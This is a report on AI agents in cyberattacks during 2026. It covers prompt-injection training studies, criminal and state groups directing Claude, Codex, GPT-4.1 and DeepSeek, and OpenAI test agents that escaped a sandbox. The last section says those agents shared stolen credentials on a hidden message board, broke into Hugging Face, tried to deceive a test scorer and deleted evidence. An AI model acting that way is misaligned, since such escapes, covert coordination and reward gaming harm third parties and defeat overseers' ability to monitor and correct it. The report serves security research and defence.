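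Anthropic has since replaced these models with Opus 5 and others, and newer models have tended to resist better. The rates are best read as evidence of how much the choice of model and the number of attempts matter, not as a forecast for an agent installed today.

### A larger collection of attacks and a weaker defence

Developers try to lower these rates by training agents on successful attacks. They usually have an AI model produce the attacks, since people can't write thousands of them by hand. In most of the comparisons in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a tool that found more successful attacks did not produce a better-protected agent.

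In the experiments, both the attacker and the target were AI models. The attacker started as a copy of the target and was trained by reinforcement learning. It received a reward when the target carried out the planted task, which made it more likely to repeat whatever had worked. He and colleagues ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. The targets were Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, two small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

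PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks against Qwen3-4B and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. Their success rates were close against the Llama model, at 27.32% for PISmith and 25.18% for RL-Hammer.

The researchers then trained each target on each collection in two ways. With imitation, the agent learned to copy what the original model did when no attack was present. With reinforcement learning, it received a reward of 1 if it finished the user's task without carrying out the planted one, and 0 otherwise. The final test used 40 tasks from another collection and three attacks not used in training. One attack used fixed text. In the other two, a language model kept rewriting the text in response to the agent's behaviour, for about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the result of the most successful attack against each agent.

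| Target and training method | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 (25.0%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 8 of 40 (20.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |

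PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Only the first gap is large. The others are one or two tasks out of 40, and one of them favours the larger collection. The result is a good reason to doubt that more attacks always make better training material, but it is too small to show that they generally make it worse.

It also does not mean that training on attacks harms an agent. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, explains that the researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had succeeded on them against the untrained Qwen3-4B. So even the weaker of the two agents in the table's top row withstood much more persistent attacks on 21 tasks where the original model had failed. The comparison is between two collections of attacks, and both probably helped.

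He and his colleagues think the attacking models found a few methods that worked and then repeated them in different words. Both tools reward variety but measure it by differences in wording, so an attacking model can score well on variety by rephrasing the same deception. An agent trained on the results may see thousands of examples but learn to resist only a few kinds of attack.

To check this, the researchers sorted the attacks by method and estimated how well the methods found so far could account for a separate set of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. RL-Hammer's score levelled off early, at about 0.2 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for the Llama model. PISmith's score stopped improving or fell after the first stages. These results fit the explanation, but a language model did the scoring, and the experiment did not isolate variety as the cause.

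Part of the difference may be because the agent that was harder to hijack also finished fewer tasks. On ordinary tasks with no attack present, the untrained Qwen3-4B finished 61.86%. After reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks it still finished 60.82%, but after training on RL-Hammer's, which made it harder to hijack, it finished only 54.64%. The Llama model is a more extreme example. Imitation training gave it some of the lowest hijacking rates in the table, but cut its success on ordinary tasks from 40.21% to about 16%. An agent that rarely finishes anything has fewer opportunities to do harm, but few people would want to use it.

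PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, gives the attacking model an extra reward for a successful attack that known methods do not explain. It then trains the agent to consider whether each action serves the user's request. Zorz reports that fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models trained this way. Attacks that kept rewriting their text succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks across the three models tested. Qwen3-4B also completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before. These results are impressive for small models, but they come from the system's designers, and much larger commercial models may respond differently.

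### From test rates to real losses

Many of these tests give the attacker advantages that are hard to get outside a test. An attacker who rewrites a message 250 times needs to see how the agent responds, and a company that watches its logs may notice long before the last attempt. He and colleagues chose tasks on which an agent had already failed. That is sensible for comparing defences, but a 47.5% success rate on such tasks cannot be generalised to the tasks agents usually do.

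A hijacked agent also has to be able to do something harmful. In the experiments, an attack counts as a success if the agent carries out the planted task in a simulated setting. In a real company, the agent may lack the permission it needs, or a person may have to approve the result. Hamsen and colleagues concluded that even a successful attack on Datadog's bug-sorting agent would not have reached any sensitive secrets. In the Nx case, the malware already controlled the machine and started the AI tools itself, but the tools delivered data less than a quarter of the time, and most of that data was worthless.

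Attackers also often have easier options. Whoever ran hackerbot-claw tried both misleading AI agents and exploiting conventional flaws, and only the latter worked. As long as many projects leave such flaws open, a criminal has limited reason to make hundreds of attempts on an agent that might yield nothing valuable.

Even with a low success rate, an attacker may still hijack some agents by writing to many at once. Hamsen and colleagues found more than 10,000 public GitHub workflows that use Anthropic's agent. If each accepted text from strangers and had the 0.24% chance per attempt estimated above for Opus 4.6, one message to each would hijack about 24 of them. Many of these projects do not accept such text, so the real number would be lower. But the Cline case suggests that a single hijacked agent can let an attacker reach thousands of machines if the agent has a path to the credentials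 for publishing popular software.

The known cases are also probably an undercount. Outsiders could study hackerbot-claw in detail because it worked in public. But when an assistant forwards a confidential email on a stranger's instructions, the company's records may show only that an authorised program sent a message, and the owner may never find out why.

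## Do attackers gain from using several AI models together?

Attackers use several AI models in one operation, and some have built teams of agents that pass work to one another. These teams seem to help mainly by letting a few people attack many organisations at once. It is much less clear whether attackers gain anything by mixing models from different companies. They may choose models based on price, which ones refuse their requests, or which accounts they have stolen. No published study compares the same attacker using one model and using several.

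Part of the evidence comes from AI companies, which can see how customers use the company's models but not how the same people use competitors' models. The rest comes from servers that attackers left open or lost control of. These servers can hold the logs of every model the attacker ran there, so they are better evidence of how the models worked together.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected intrusions that it later attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in "a small number of cases". Campus Technology's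 *Cyber Espionage Campaign Exploits Claude Code Tool to Infiltrate Global Targets* (2025) adds that people chose the targets. Claude then carried out attacks itself instead of only giving advice.

The best-known figure from this case, repeated in Longterm Wiki's *How hackers turned Claude Code into a cyber weapon*, is that Claude automated 80–90% of the work. It is unclear what this means, because the shares of commands, working hours and decisions could be very different. Choosing whom to attack, for example, takes few steps but matters more than most other steps. Outsiders can't recalculate the figure without Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how capable its model appears. The group tried to enter thirty organisations, but that number is a poor measure of the damage.

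Only Claude appears in this account. That may be because the group used nothing else, or because Anthropic could not see the rest.

### A novice with two coding agents

*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published by the research group OALABS in June 2026, describes an attacker who installed two companies' agents, Claude Code and Codex, on someone else's server. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's working files and passed them on. The files contained more than 1,000 sessions, with the attacker's requests, the agents' actions and the models' written reasoning. OALABS had Claude write a program to sort the logs because there was so much to read.

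The files documented break-ins at 14 or more companies. Claude Opus 4.5 did nearly all of the attacking. It searched for exposed services, wrote exploits, tested its access and collected data and credentials, often after an instruction as short as "recon this". Codex had a small part, which VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes as research, reviewing reports and examining a machine. The attacker could probably have managed without Codex, although headlines gave the two agents equal prominence.

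The attacker had little expertise. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he asked Claude for help with a CV that included a full name, location and education history, and the researchers concluded that he was a young man in Addis Ababa. After each successful break-in, Claude wrote a report estimating the value of the stolen data. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* says he also tried to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. There is no confirmation in the logs that he made any money.

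Refusals gave the attacker little reason to change models. Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one, a combined rate of fewer than one per hundred sessions. Most concerned selling or otherwise profiting from the data, which both models flagged. Codex's lower count doesn't show that it was more permissive, since it was given far less work.

He may not have deliberately chosen Claude, since someone who steals agents gets whichever ones their victims had installed. The copy he used had belonged to a software developer whose machine was broken into on 2 February, and he moved it to his own server two weeks later. His files also held other stolen copies of Claude.

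### Claude and GPT-4.1 in Mexico

The break-ins at Mexican government agencies are a clearer example of two companies' models doing different jobs. Gambit Security investigated the break-ins, which took place between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Check Point, another security company, notes that the researchers learned what had happened only after recovering material from servers the attacker controlled.

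Claude Code executed about 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. AI Era's *Gambit Security*, a secondary summary of the investigation, cites Gambit's count of 1,088 prompts and 5,317 AI-executed commands across 34 sessions. That is about five commands per prompt, so the attacker was still giving directions quite often.

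The attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which news reports often call ChatGPT, to analyse files stolen with Claude's help. Financial Radars' *AI-Assisted Hackers Blamed for Massive Security Breach* (2026) describes nearly 2,600 reports made from the stolen files and then fed back into Claude. One company's model was therefore producing material for another's, though the attacker arranged this and the models did not choose to cooperate. It is less certain whether the reports changed what Claude attacked next.

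Live Science lists 195 million identities with detailed tax records and 15.5 million vehicle registrations among the stolen data. Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants, so the first number must include duplicates, people who have died or other records that don't each match a different living resident. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* puts the stolen data at 150 gigabytes.

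Reports differ on some basic facts. Check Point and SC Media describe a single operator, while Live Science describes a small group. Most reports count nine agencies, but ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* counts at least ten, including a financial institution. Anthropic and OpenAI banned the accounts involved.

GPT-4.1 helped the attacker find the useful files among thousands of stolen ones, work that could have kept several people busy. But Claude can also summarise documents, and the attacker may have preferred GPT-4.1 for its price, its usage limits or the quality of its summaries. Without testing Claude on the same files, we can only guess how much the attacker gained from using a second company's model.

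### Supervisors and executors in four hacking groups

CrowdStrike found four groups that had used Claude and DeepSeek models in attacks between May and August 2026. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. The researchers could see which models each group ran because all four had left their AI infrastructure open to anyone on the web, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relays a WIRED article.

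A group working in Spanish and English compromised at least 15 organisations while targeting health care in Argentina. CrowdStrike saw evidence that the group took credentials and medical records from at least one of them. The group used Claude Opus 4.5, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in a harness with two main roles. A "Supervisor" agent running in Claude Code chose the steps of an attack, and an "Executor" agent carried them out.

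The Chinese-speaking group mostly used Claude Opus 4.8, with DeepSeek Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in smaller roles. It reached Claude through an intermediary service that could fall back on other AI tools. Claude Code gathered information, a person chose a course of action, and the agent then attacked without further direction. The group compromised government targets in Brazil and Colombia and also went after companies in Brazil and the United States.

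The other two groups were less skilled. One spoke Russian and seemed to want money. The other spoke Indonesian and broke into several government domains in Indonesia, one in Bangladesh and some private targets. Both used basic harnesses that anyone can obtain. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) quotes CrowdStrike as saying that they still got into "numerous organizations". This suggests that an attacker doesn't need an elaborate team of agents. CrowdStrike concluded that the main barrier to a larger campaign was the budget for tokens, the units in which AI companies usually charge, rather than the difficulty of the engineering.

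If cost is the main barrier, it makes sense to mix expensive and cheap models. Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on adversaries, told WIRED that legitimate users also shift as much work as possible to older models when costs rise. In almost all cases, the attackers were using older models. Meyers saw the groups quickly exploit large numbers of common, preventable weaknesses, but he saw no new exploits. People did some of the initial probing before the agents took over.

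CrowdStrike reported two further cases in October, both involving ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for testing network security. *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers took data from financial institutions. Bot Mutiny notes that exposed folders in that case held Claude Code session histories. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes attackers who combined ARTEX with a DeepSeek model and another commercial model against several high-value targets. Such combinations are evidently no longer unusual, but that alone doesn't prove they work better.

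### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases of misuse that the company had disrupted since December 2025. It describes how attackers organised teams of agents in more detail than CrowdStrike's findings do. The table describes four of the operations.

| Attacker | Organisations targeted | How the agents divided the work | What the attacker took |
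|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian espionage operator | More than 20 | Agents checked whether security products recognised the attacker's malware, and rebuilt it if they did | Mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts, software for a drone's vision system, over 300,000 national identity records |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 | A lead agent split up jobs and gave them to many subagents working in parallel | Students' personal data, citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses |
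| French-speaking political activist | 42, with access gained to at least 14 | Subagents explored systems, reviewed code and vetted findings from different AI models | An estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes, including records of party donors and members |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in one campaign, besides earlier victims | Agents looked for ways in side by side, and the harness re-tested what they found | Keys for several companies' AI models, and about 26 gigabytes from one earlier victim |

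The figure for the suspected Russian operator includes organisations that appeared only in planning or reconnaissance, so it is not a count of break-ins. The operation obtained email records from at least eight organisations. Anthropic links the operator to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, based on similar methods and targets and on other published reports. The human operator chose the individual targets and otherwise mostly adjusted the agents' instructions. The agents prepared phishing emails, managed the infrastructure and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

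The Chinese-speaking group's agents saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so a new session could pick up where the last one stopped. This helps with a problem Pedhapati had in the spring, when in long sessions Claude lost track of what it had already tried. But the improvement came from the harness, and it would help an attacker with a single agent just as much.

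This group also shows that the gains can be uneven. More agents let it look at far more targets than its members could pursue themselves. The agents scanned government networks in several parts of the world, and thirteen of the agents collected public documents on a schedule, unsupervised. The members focused their hands-on work on victims in China.

In all its cases, Anthropic found that people made the decisions that mattered most to them themselves, such as whom to attack and how to make money from the results. A person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. A larger team of agents may therefore get more work done without doing more harm.

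The Russian-speaking criminal's campaign also included a successful attack on an AI-assisted system. The criminal planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system and got it to hand over the credentials it held. The same method failed against the agents at Datadog and ambient-code. Anthropic's account leaves open whether a person or a model wrote the instructions, so this may not have been one AI manipulating another. The criminal then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Claude, but never did.

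The stolen keys let a program use a company's AI models at the company's expense. In this campaign and others, attackers moved their own work onto a victim's keys as soon as they had them. The French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month. Anthropic notes that such keys can be sold, provide free computing power, and make the activity appear to come from their owner. A mixture of models in an attacker's records can therefore be a sign of opportunistic theft more than planning.

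Anthropic could see the activist's subagents vetting findings from several models, because that work passed through Claude. It could not see everything the activist had asked the other models to do, or how useful their answers were, so its evidence on whether the activist gained from using several models is limited. OpenAI would have the same difficulty with the Mexican case, where it could observe GPT-4.1 sorting files but not Claude breaking into the agencies.

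Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied logs that hackers had accidentally exposed from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so its evidence is less tied to one AI company. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the logs came from attackers of all skill levels, most of whom used closed models, which run only through their makers' services. Careful attackers are probably missing from this collection because they are less likely to expose their logs.

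### Which combinations seem to help

Attackers who use more models do not obviously break into more organisations. The novice who worked almost entirely through one Claude model broke into at least 14 companies. The group in Argentina, which used two Claude models, a DeepSeek model and a purpose-built harness, broke into at least 15 organisations. The comparison is rough, because a hospital network is a different target from a small company with an unpatched server, and the operations may have lasted different lengths of time. Still, if mixing models gave attackers a very large advantage, these cases would probably show some sign of it.

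Stronger evidence suggests that attackers gain from organising the work well. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, meaning how an attacker arranges and directs the AI's work, now separates high-risk from low-risk attackers better than technical skill does. Anthropic chose the accounts and judged the risk itself. An attacker can also orchestrate many copies of one model, so the finding supports the use of teams of agents but provides little evidence about whether mixing different models helps.

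**Switching after a refusal or a ban.** CrowdStrike's researchers concluded that the groups used several models partly because their safeguards differ, which Meyers said was true "even from one company". The exposed servers show which models the groups had available, but no one has published a count of tasks that one model refused and another then completed. Attackers in all of the main cases got past at least some refusals, so a second model was useful to them but perhaps not essential. A second model could matter more after a ban. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the accounts in the Mexican case, but DeepSeek could not cut off an attacker who had downloaded one of its models and ran it privately. This is an inference from how open-weight models work, and none of these cases documents an attacker who carried on that way after a ban.

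**Dividing work by strength.** The Mexican records show that Claude executed commands and GPT-4.1 analysed data, but the reason for this division is inferred. The reason the group in Argentina had both a large and a small Claude model is also inferred. Companies commonly give routine steps to a small model to save money, and the group may have done the same. An attacker with a fixed budget could use the savings to attack more victims, even if the cheaper model is worse at everything.

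**Attackers can have one model check another's findings.** The activist's subagents did this, and Codex reviewed reports for the novice. Checking could make the reports more reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the flaws a model reports are real, and a second model approves 90% of the real ones and 30% of the false ones. Of every 100 reports, it approves 45 real flaws and 15 false ones, so the share that are real rises from 50% to 75%. The gain shrinks if both models tend to make the same mistakes, which is a reason to choose the second from another company. No published case includes a measurement of such a gain. Attackers can also try the supposed flaw on the target, which software reviewers often cannot do. The Russian-speaking criminal's harness re-tested findings for working access. A second model's opinion is most useful when trying the flaw would be slow or would alert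 the victim.

**Exchanging messages directly.** The Supervisor and Executor in Argentina passed instructions to other agents, as did the lead agent in the Chinese-speaking group. These exchanges let jobs run in parallel without a person forwarding each result. But the attackers designed the roles and the channels, much as the makers of ordinary coding products do. Where the roles are known, the agents giving orders ran in Claude Code. There is no clear record of models from different companies exchanging messages during an attack. METR (2026) examined the best-documented direct exchanges, in which OpenAI's own agents used an unapproved message board during a test.

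## What did OpenAI's agents do to Hugging Face in July 2026?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. The agents had escaped their sandbox, shared findings on an improvised message board and collected credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet. OpenAI had not told them to attack Hugging Face and did not learn that they had until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. This is the clearest public case of AI agents working together in a break-in.

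### A hacking test without the usual safeguards

The intrusion began in the part of Hugging Face's system that processes datasets uploaded to its online repository, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Servers there routinely open files from strangers and prepare them for viewing.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to find a vulnerability in software and write a working exploit for it. Each task has a "flag", a piece of text that the agent should be able to obtain only by using the exploit. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, led the development of ExploitGym but had no part in OpenAI's run. Many early reports wrongly described the test as OpenAI's own, a mistake that the security company SecureLayer7 also made and later corrected.

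OpenAI uses such tests to measure the most a model can do. It switched off the filters that block attack code because they would have hidden this. It also used short, general instructions and let some agents do far more reasoning than its customers can buy. These choices make sense for a measurement, but they left the sandbox as the main restraint on the agents.

Some of the tasks may have had no solution. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in any of OpenAI's attempts. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which suggests that agents mostly looked for another way when the intended one failed.

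Two models took part. An unreleased model, called the internal research model here, carried out most of the activity. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, had a smaller role.

The agents' sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents needed to install packages of ready-made code. OpenAI therefore gave them an internal package service, a copy of JFrog's Artifactory software, which could fetch packages from outside. Agents in separate tests used the same service with the same credential. If an agent found a way to misuse the service, it could send traffic out of the sandbox or leave messages for other agents.

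### First notes in May and a partial clean-up in July

The first known message dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach and left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found notes like this one, and over time they began to leave their own. They needed no exploit, because the shared credential already let them write files.

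On 26 May, agents reached the internet through a flaw in the package service, partly by using information from the message board. The same day, agents that had some approved web access for unrelated research found six Hugging Face user credentials exposed online. They used them to create a repository on Hugging Face and a relay for web traffic. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July intrusion, which came more than six weeks later.

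A month later, agents taking ExploitGym found another flaw, which gave them administrator control of the package service on 26 June. They kept it for over a week, until their activity overloaded the service and it failed late on 4 July. When OpenAI's responders investigated the next day, they found an unauthorised user account and other signs of an intruder with administrator access. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws they knew about and reported the main one to JFrog. A rebuilt copy was running by 6 July, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

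This dealt with the flaws the agents had already used, but agents with reduced safeguards could still send requests to a service that had access to the internet, which had made those flaws so useful. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. Another succeeded just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about a day after the tests resumed. That afternoon agents found a different place in the service to leave notes, and the message board was working again.

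### From exposed credentials to control of clusters

On 9 July the agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, had left open to the public. It ran outside OpenAI's network, so the agents could attack others from it. Modal says its own platform and isolation were not breached. The agents also found another company's user credential in a public archive of leaked text and used that account to store files. OpenAI disclosed in late July that the agents had accessed four public services besides Hugging Face (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*).

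The next morning an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on the site and posted them on the message board. They belonged to ordinary users, who could upload material but had no access to the company's internal systems. Early on 11 July an agent used this kind of access to upload a dataset that exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face processed files. The server that opened it returned private information from its environment, including credentials for Hugging Face's live systems. Less than half an hour later, those credentials were on the message board too.

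At 16:07 UTC that day, an agent used a second flaw in the same processing system to run its own command on one of Hugging Face's workers, the server programs that process datasets. Other agents reproduced the method or used the results. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one worker to administrator-level control across several clusters in under 13 hours. A cluster is a group of machines managed as one system, so an administrator can usually start programs on any of them and read the credentials stored there.

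A mistake in Hugging Face's set-up made this much easier. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by a technology firm, explains that one stolen internal credential opened several clusters because it had far too many privileges. noze considers this error more useful to the intruders at that moment than all the previously unknown flaws they had found. That is a strong claim, since they needed some of those flaws to reach the credential, but the error explains how quickly a break-in on one worker became a much larger one.

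Between 11 and 13 July the agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They connected the outside application to the private network, downloaded four private code repositories and proposed a change to one of them in order to trigger the automated jobs that run on new code. Nobody merged the change into the main code. The last action that Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after its security team had cut off the agents' network access.

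Much of this would have been familiar to an experienced human attacker. Hugging Face found it unusual that the agents could test so many routes and replace failed ones so quickly. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Nobody has repeated the attack with human specialists, so the size of the agents' advantage is unknown.

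### Wide access and a narrower loss

OpenAI found that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and taken full control of at least one production machine. Several workers can run on the same machine, so the 41 workers may have been on fewer than 41 machines. noze describes a foothold on eleven machines.

The agents had access to much more than they took. Hugging Face reports that they accessed the contents of five customer datasets, according to the timeline summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The names and files of all five suggest a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a related test. The agents also read some records of searches on the dataset service. Hugging Face found no effect on the other models, datasets and software packages that customers use.

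This is little damage from an intruder with such wide access. The agents could change Hugging Face's private code, and many people run models and software downloaded from the company. A criminal in the same position might have tried to plant malware in something popular. Hugging Face checked for this and found its published software clean. The damage was limited partly by Hugging Face's defences and partly because the agents were mainly looking for material related to their test.

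One agent also encrypted a 16-megabyte private archive of test material and uploaded it to a public dataset, and others brought a 731-megabyte private file back into OpenAI's research environment. Hugging Face therefore had to look for its data in public places and at OpenAI, as well as check its own servers.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. By then it had reported the attack to law enforcement and replaced the affected credentials. It had also concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but it did not know whose agents they were or which model they used.

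Hugging Face had been slow to notice the attack. 11 July was a Saturday, and the agents had about two and a half days inside the company's systems. Its first disclosure said that AI-assisted monitoring had connected several warning signs and flagged the attack. Later, noze said the security systems produced warnings but failed to combine them while the attack was under way, whereas TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* said the systems did combine them but did not alert the staff on call. Either way, no responder got an urgent enough warning in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

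OpenAI did not recognise its own agents in the disclosure. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents attacking the company's own research systems. That day, agents took control of a cluster there and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. At that point, they had no reason to connect the events with Hugging Face.

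On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the July attack. Its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised it was responsible. Hugging Face might well have traced the attack to OpenAI before long even if OpenAI had not called, since it already had the server's name.

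OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the models' anomalous activity and that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its side. OpenAI's team had noticed agents attacking OpenAI, six days after the last action against Hugging Face, but readers could easily take the statement to mean that both companies had independently noticed the same attack.

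The July statement and the August report also describe the main model differently. In July, OpenAI called it "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August, OpenAI called it an internal prototype that the company had never intended to release. The correction matters for judging how soon the public might have had access to the model, because "pre-release" suggests that OpenAI was preparing to release it.

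### Warnings that OpenAI had before the attack

OpenAI had several opportunities to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its internal teams saw an agent use the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team did with this information. Stopping the tests then would have ended the agents' contact almost seven weeks before the intrusion.

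On 27 June a monitoring tool warned that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and understood that its agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. This decision is harder to excuse than the silence in May, because the responders had identified the cause and the method. They may have thought such activity was normal for a hacking test.

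The July outage was OpenAI's third warning. By then responders had evidence that an intruder had administrator privileges on the package service, yet the tests resumed within two days. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents either did not know about the message board at that time or did not grasp its significance. It acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

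OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning that its models produce while they work. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were trying to do. But people received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, so better monitoring would have helped only if they had acted on it. OpenAI has also introduced a rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rule addresses the June mistake more directly.

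### What the production safeguards might have changed

OpenAI argues, based on experiments it ran after the attack, that its commercial products would not have behaved like the agents in the test. When the models ran with the harness and instructions that Codex customers get, their tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI also showed records of the attack to a second model, which reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. This model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested.

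Even a hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the attack, in which about 700 agents took part. If each had been a hundred times less likely to join, about seven would still have joined, and a single agent could post a stolen credential for all the others. But fewer agents would have found fewer flaws and had less to share, so the real reduction could be greater than this calculation suggests. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not publish enough detail for outsiders to judge how often the safeguards would fail.

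OpenAI also could not have used all of these safeguards and still run the same test, because its commercial filters would have flagged the exploit-writing that ExploitGym requires. The experiments are therefore more relevant to customers' use of Codex than to the next test of what an unrestricted model can do. For such tests, OpenAI is tightening the sandbox with separate layers of isolation and much less access to outside networks.

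### Comparing OpenAI's account with Hugging Face's timeline

Hugging Face published a technical timeline in late July, a month before OpenAI's report. Its investigators recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside application at Modal and matched them with records from Hugging Face's servers. They reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. About 44% of these fell on 11 July, the day the agents got in. The investigators used an open-weight model to decode the material after commercial models refused some of the work.

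The two companies agree on the main events and on the kinds of flaws the agents used at Hugging Face. The most obvious difference is that Hugging Face writes about "the agent", while OpenAI describes many agents in separate tests. OpenAI was better placed to know how many agents there were, because Hugging Face saw the commands arriving from the outside application but could not see the message board inside OpenAI's network.

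They also disagree about when the agents gained full control inside the application at Modal. OpenAI's first confirmed instance was at 11:34 UTC on 9 July, while noze gives 04:01, from Hugging Face's timeline. The earlier time is probably more accurate because Hugging Face had logs from the application itself. OpenAI may have lacked a record of the first commands.

OpenAI's report is inconsistent about how many clusters the agents had administrator access to. One passage describes such access to one cluster and less control over a second, while another describes it across multiple clusters. Hugging Face, which knows its own systems best, reports several, and its account also fits the 13-hour figure better.

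Accounts of the agents' purpose differ more. Hugging Face inferred from the commands that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research told Fortune that the agents already knew how to produce the flags, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could deceive it. This second explanation is more convincing because METR and Redwood Research had read the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face could not do.

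### What the agents left in public

A third account, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, appeared on 25 September. Three people at Parse, a start-up whose product OpenAI's agents had tried to use in June, were looking for traces of that activity. They found a series of shortened web links containing fragments of code, some of it meant for Hugging Face's internal network. The account presents what they and five other researchers found when they followed the links.

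The agents had created almost a million of them, and the researchers recovered more than 80,000 pieces of code and data. That number can't be compared with the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's timeline, because it counts items the agents posted, many of which could be copies or parts of the same work. Hugging Face confirmed that the items matched material from its own investigation and said they duplicated items it already knew about. This establishes the link to the July attack and gives no reason to think that Hugging Face had missed most of it.

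The material shows that the agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their test, kept taking data despite signs that it was sensitive, and tried to delete evidence of what they had done. They also tried to send questions to other companies' language models through Hugging Face. One agent labelled servers and credentials "LOOT", but this is weak evidence about its motives because the word is common in hackers' writing, which language models learn from.

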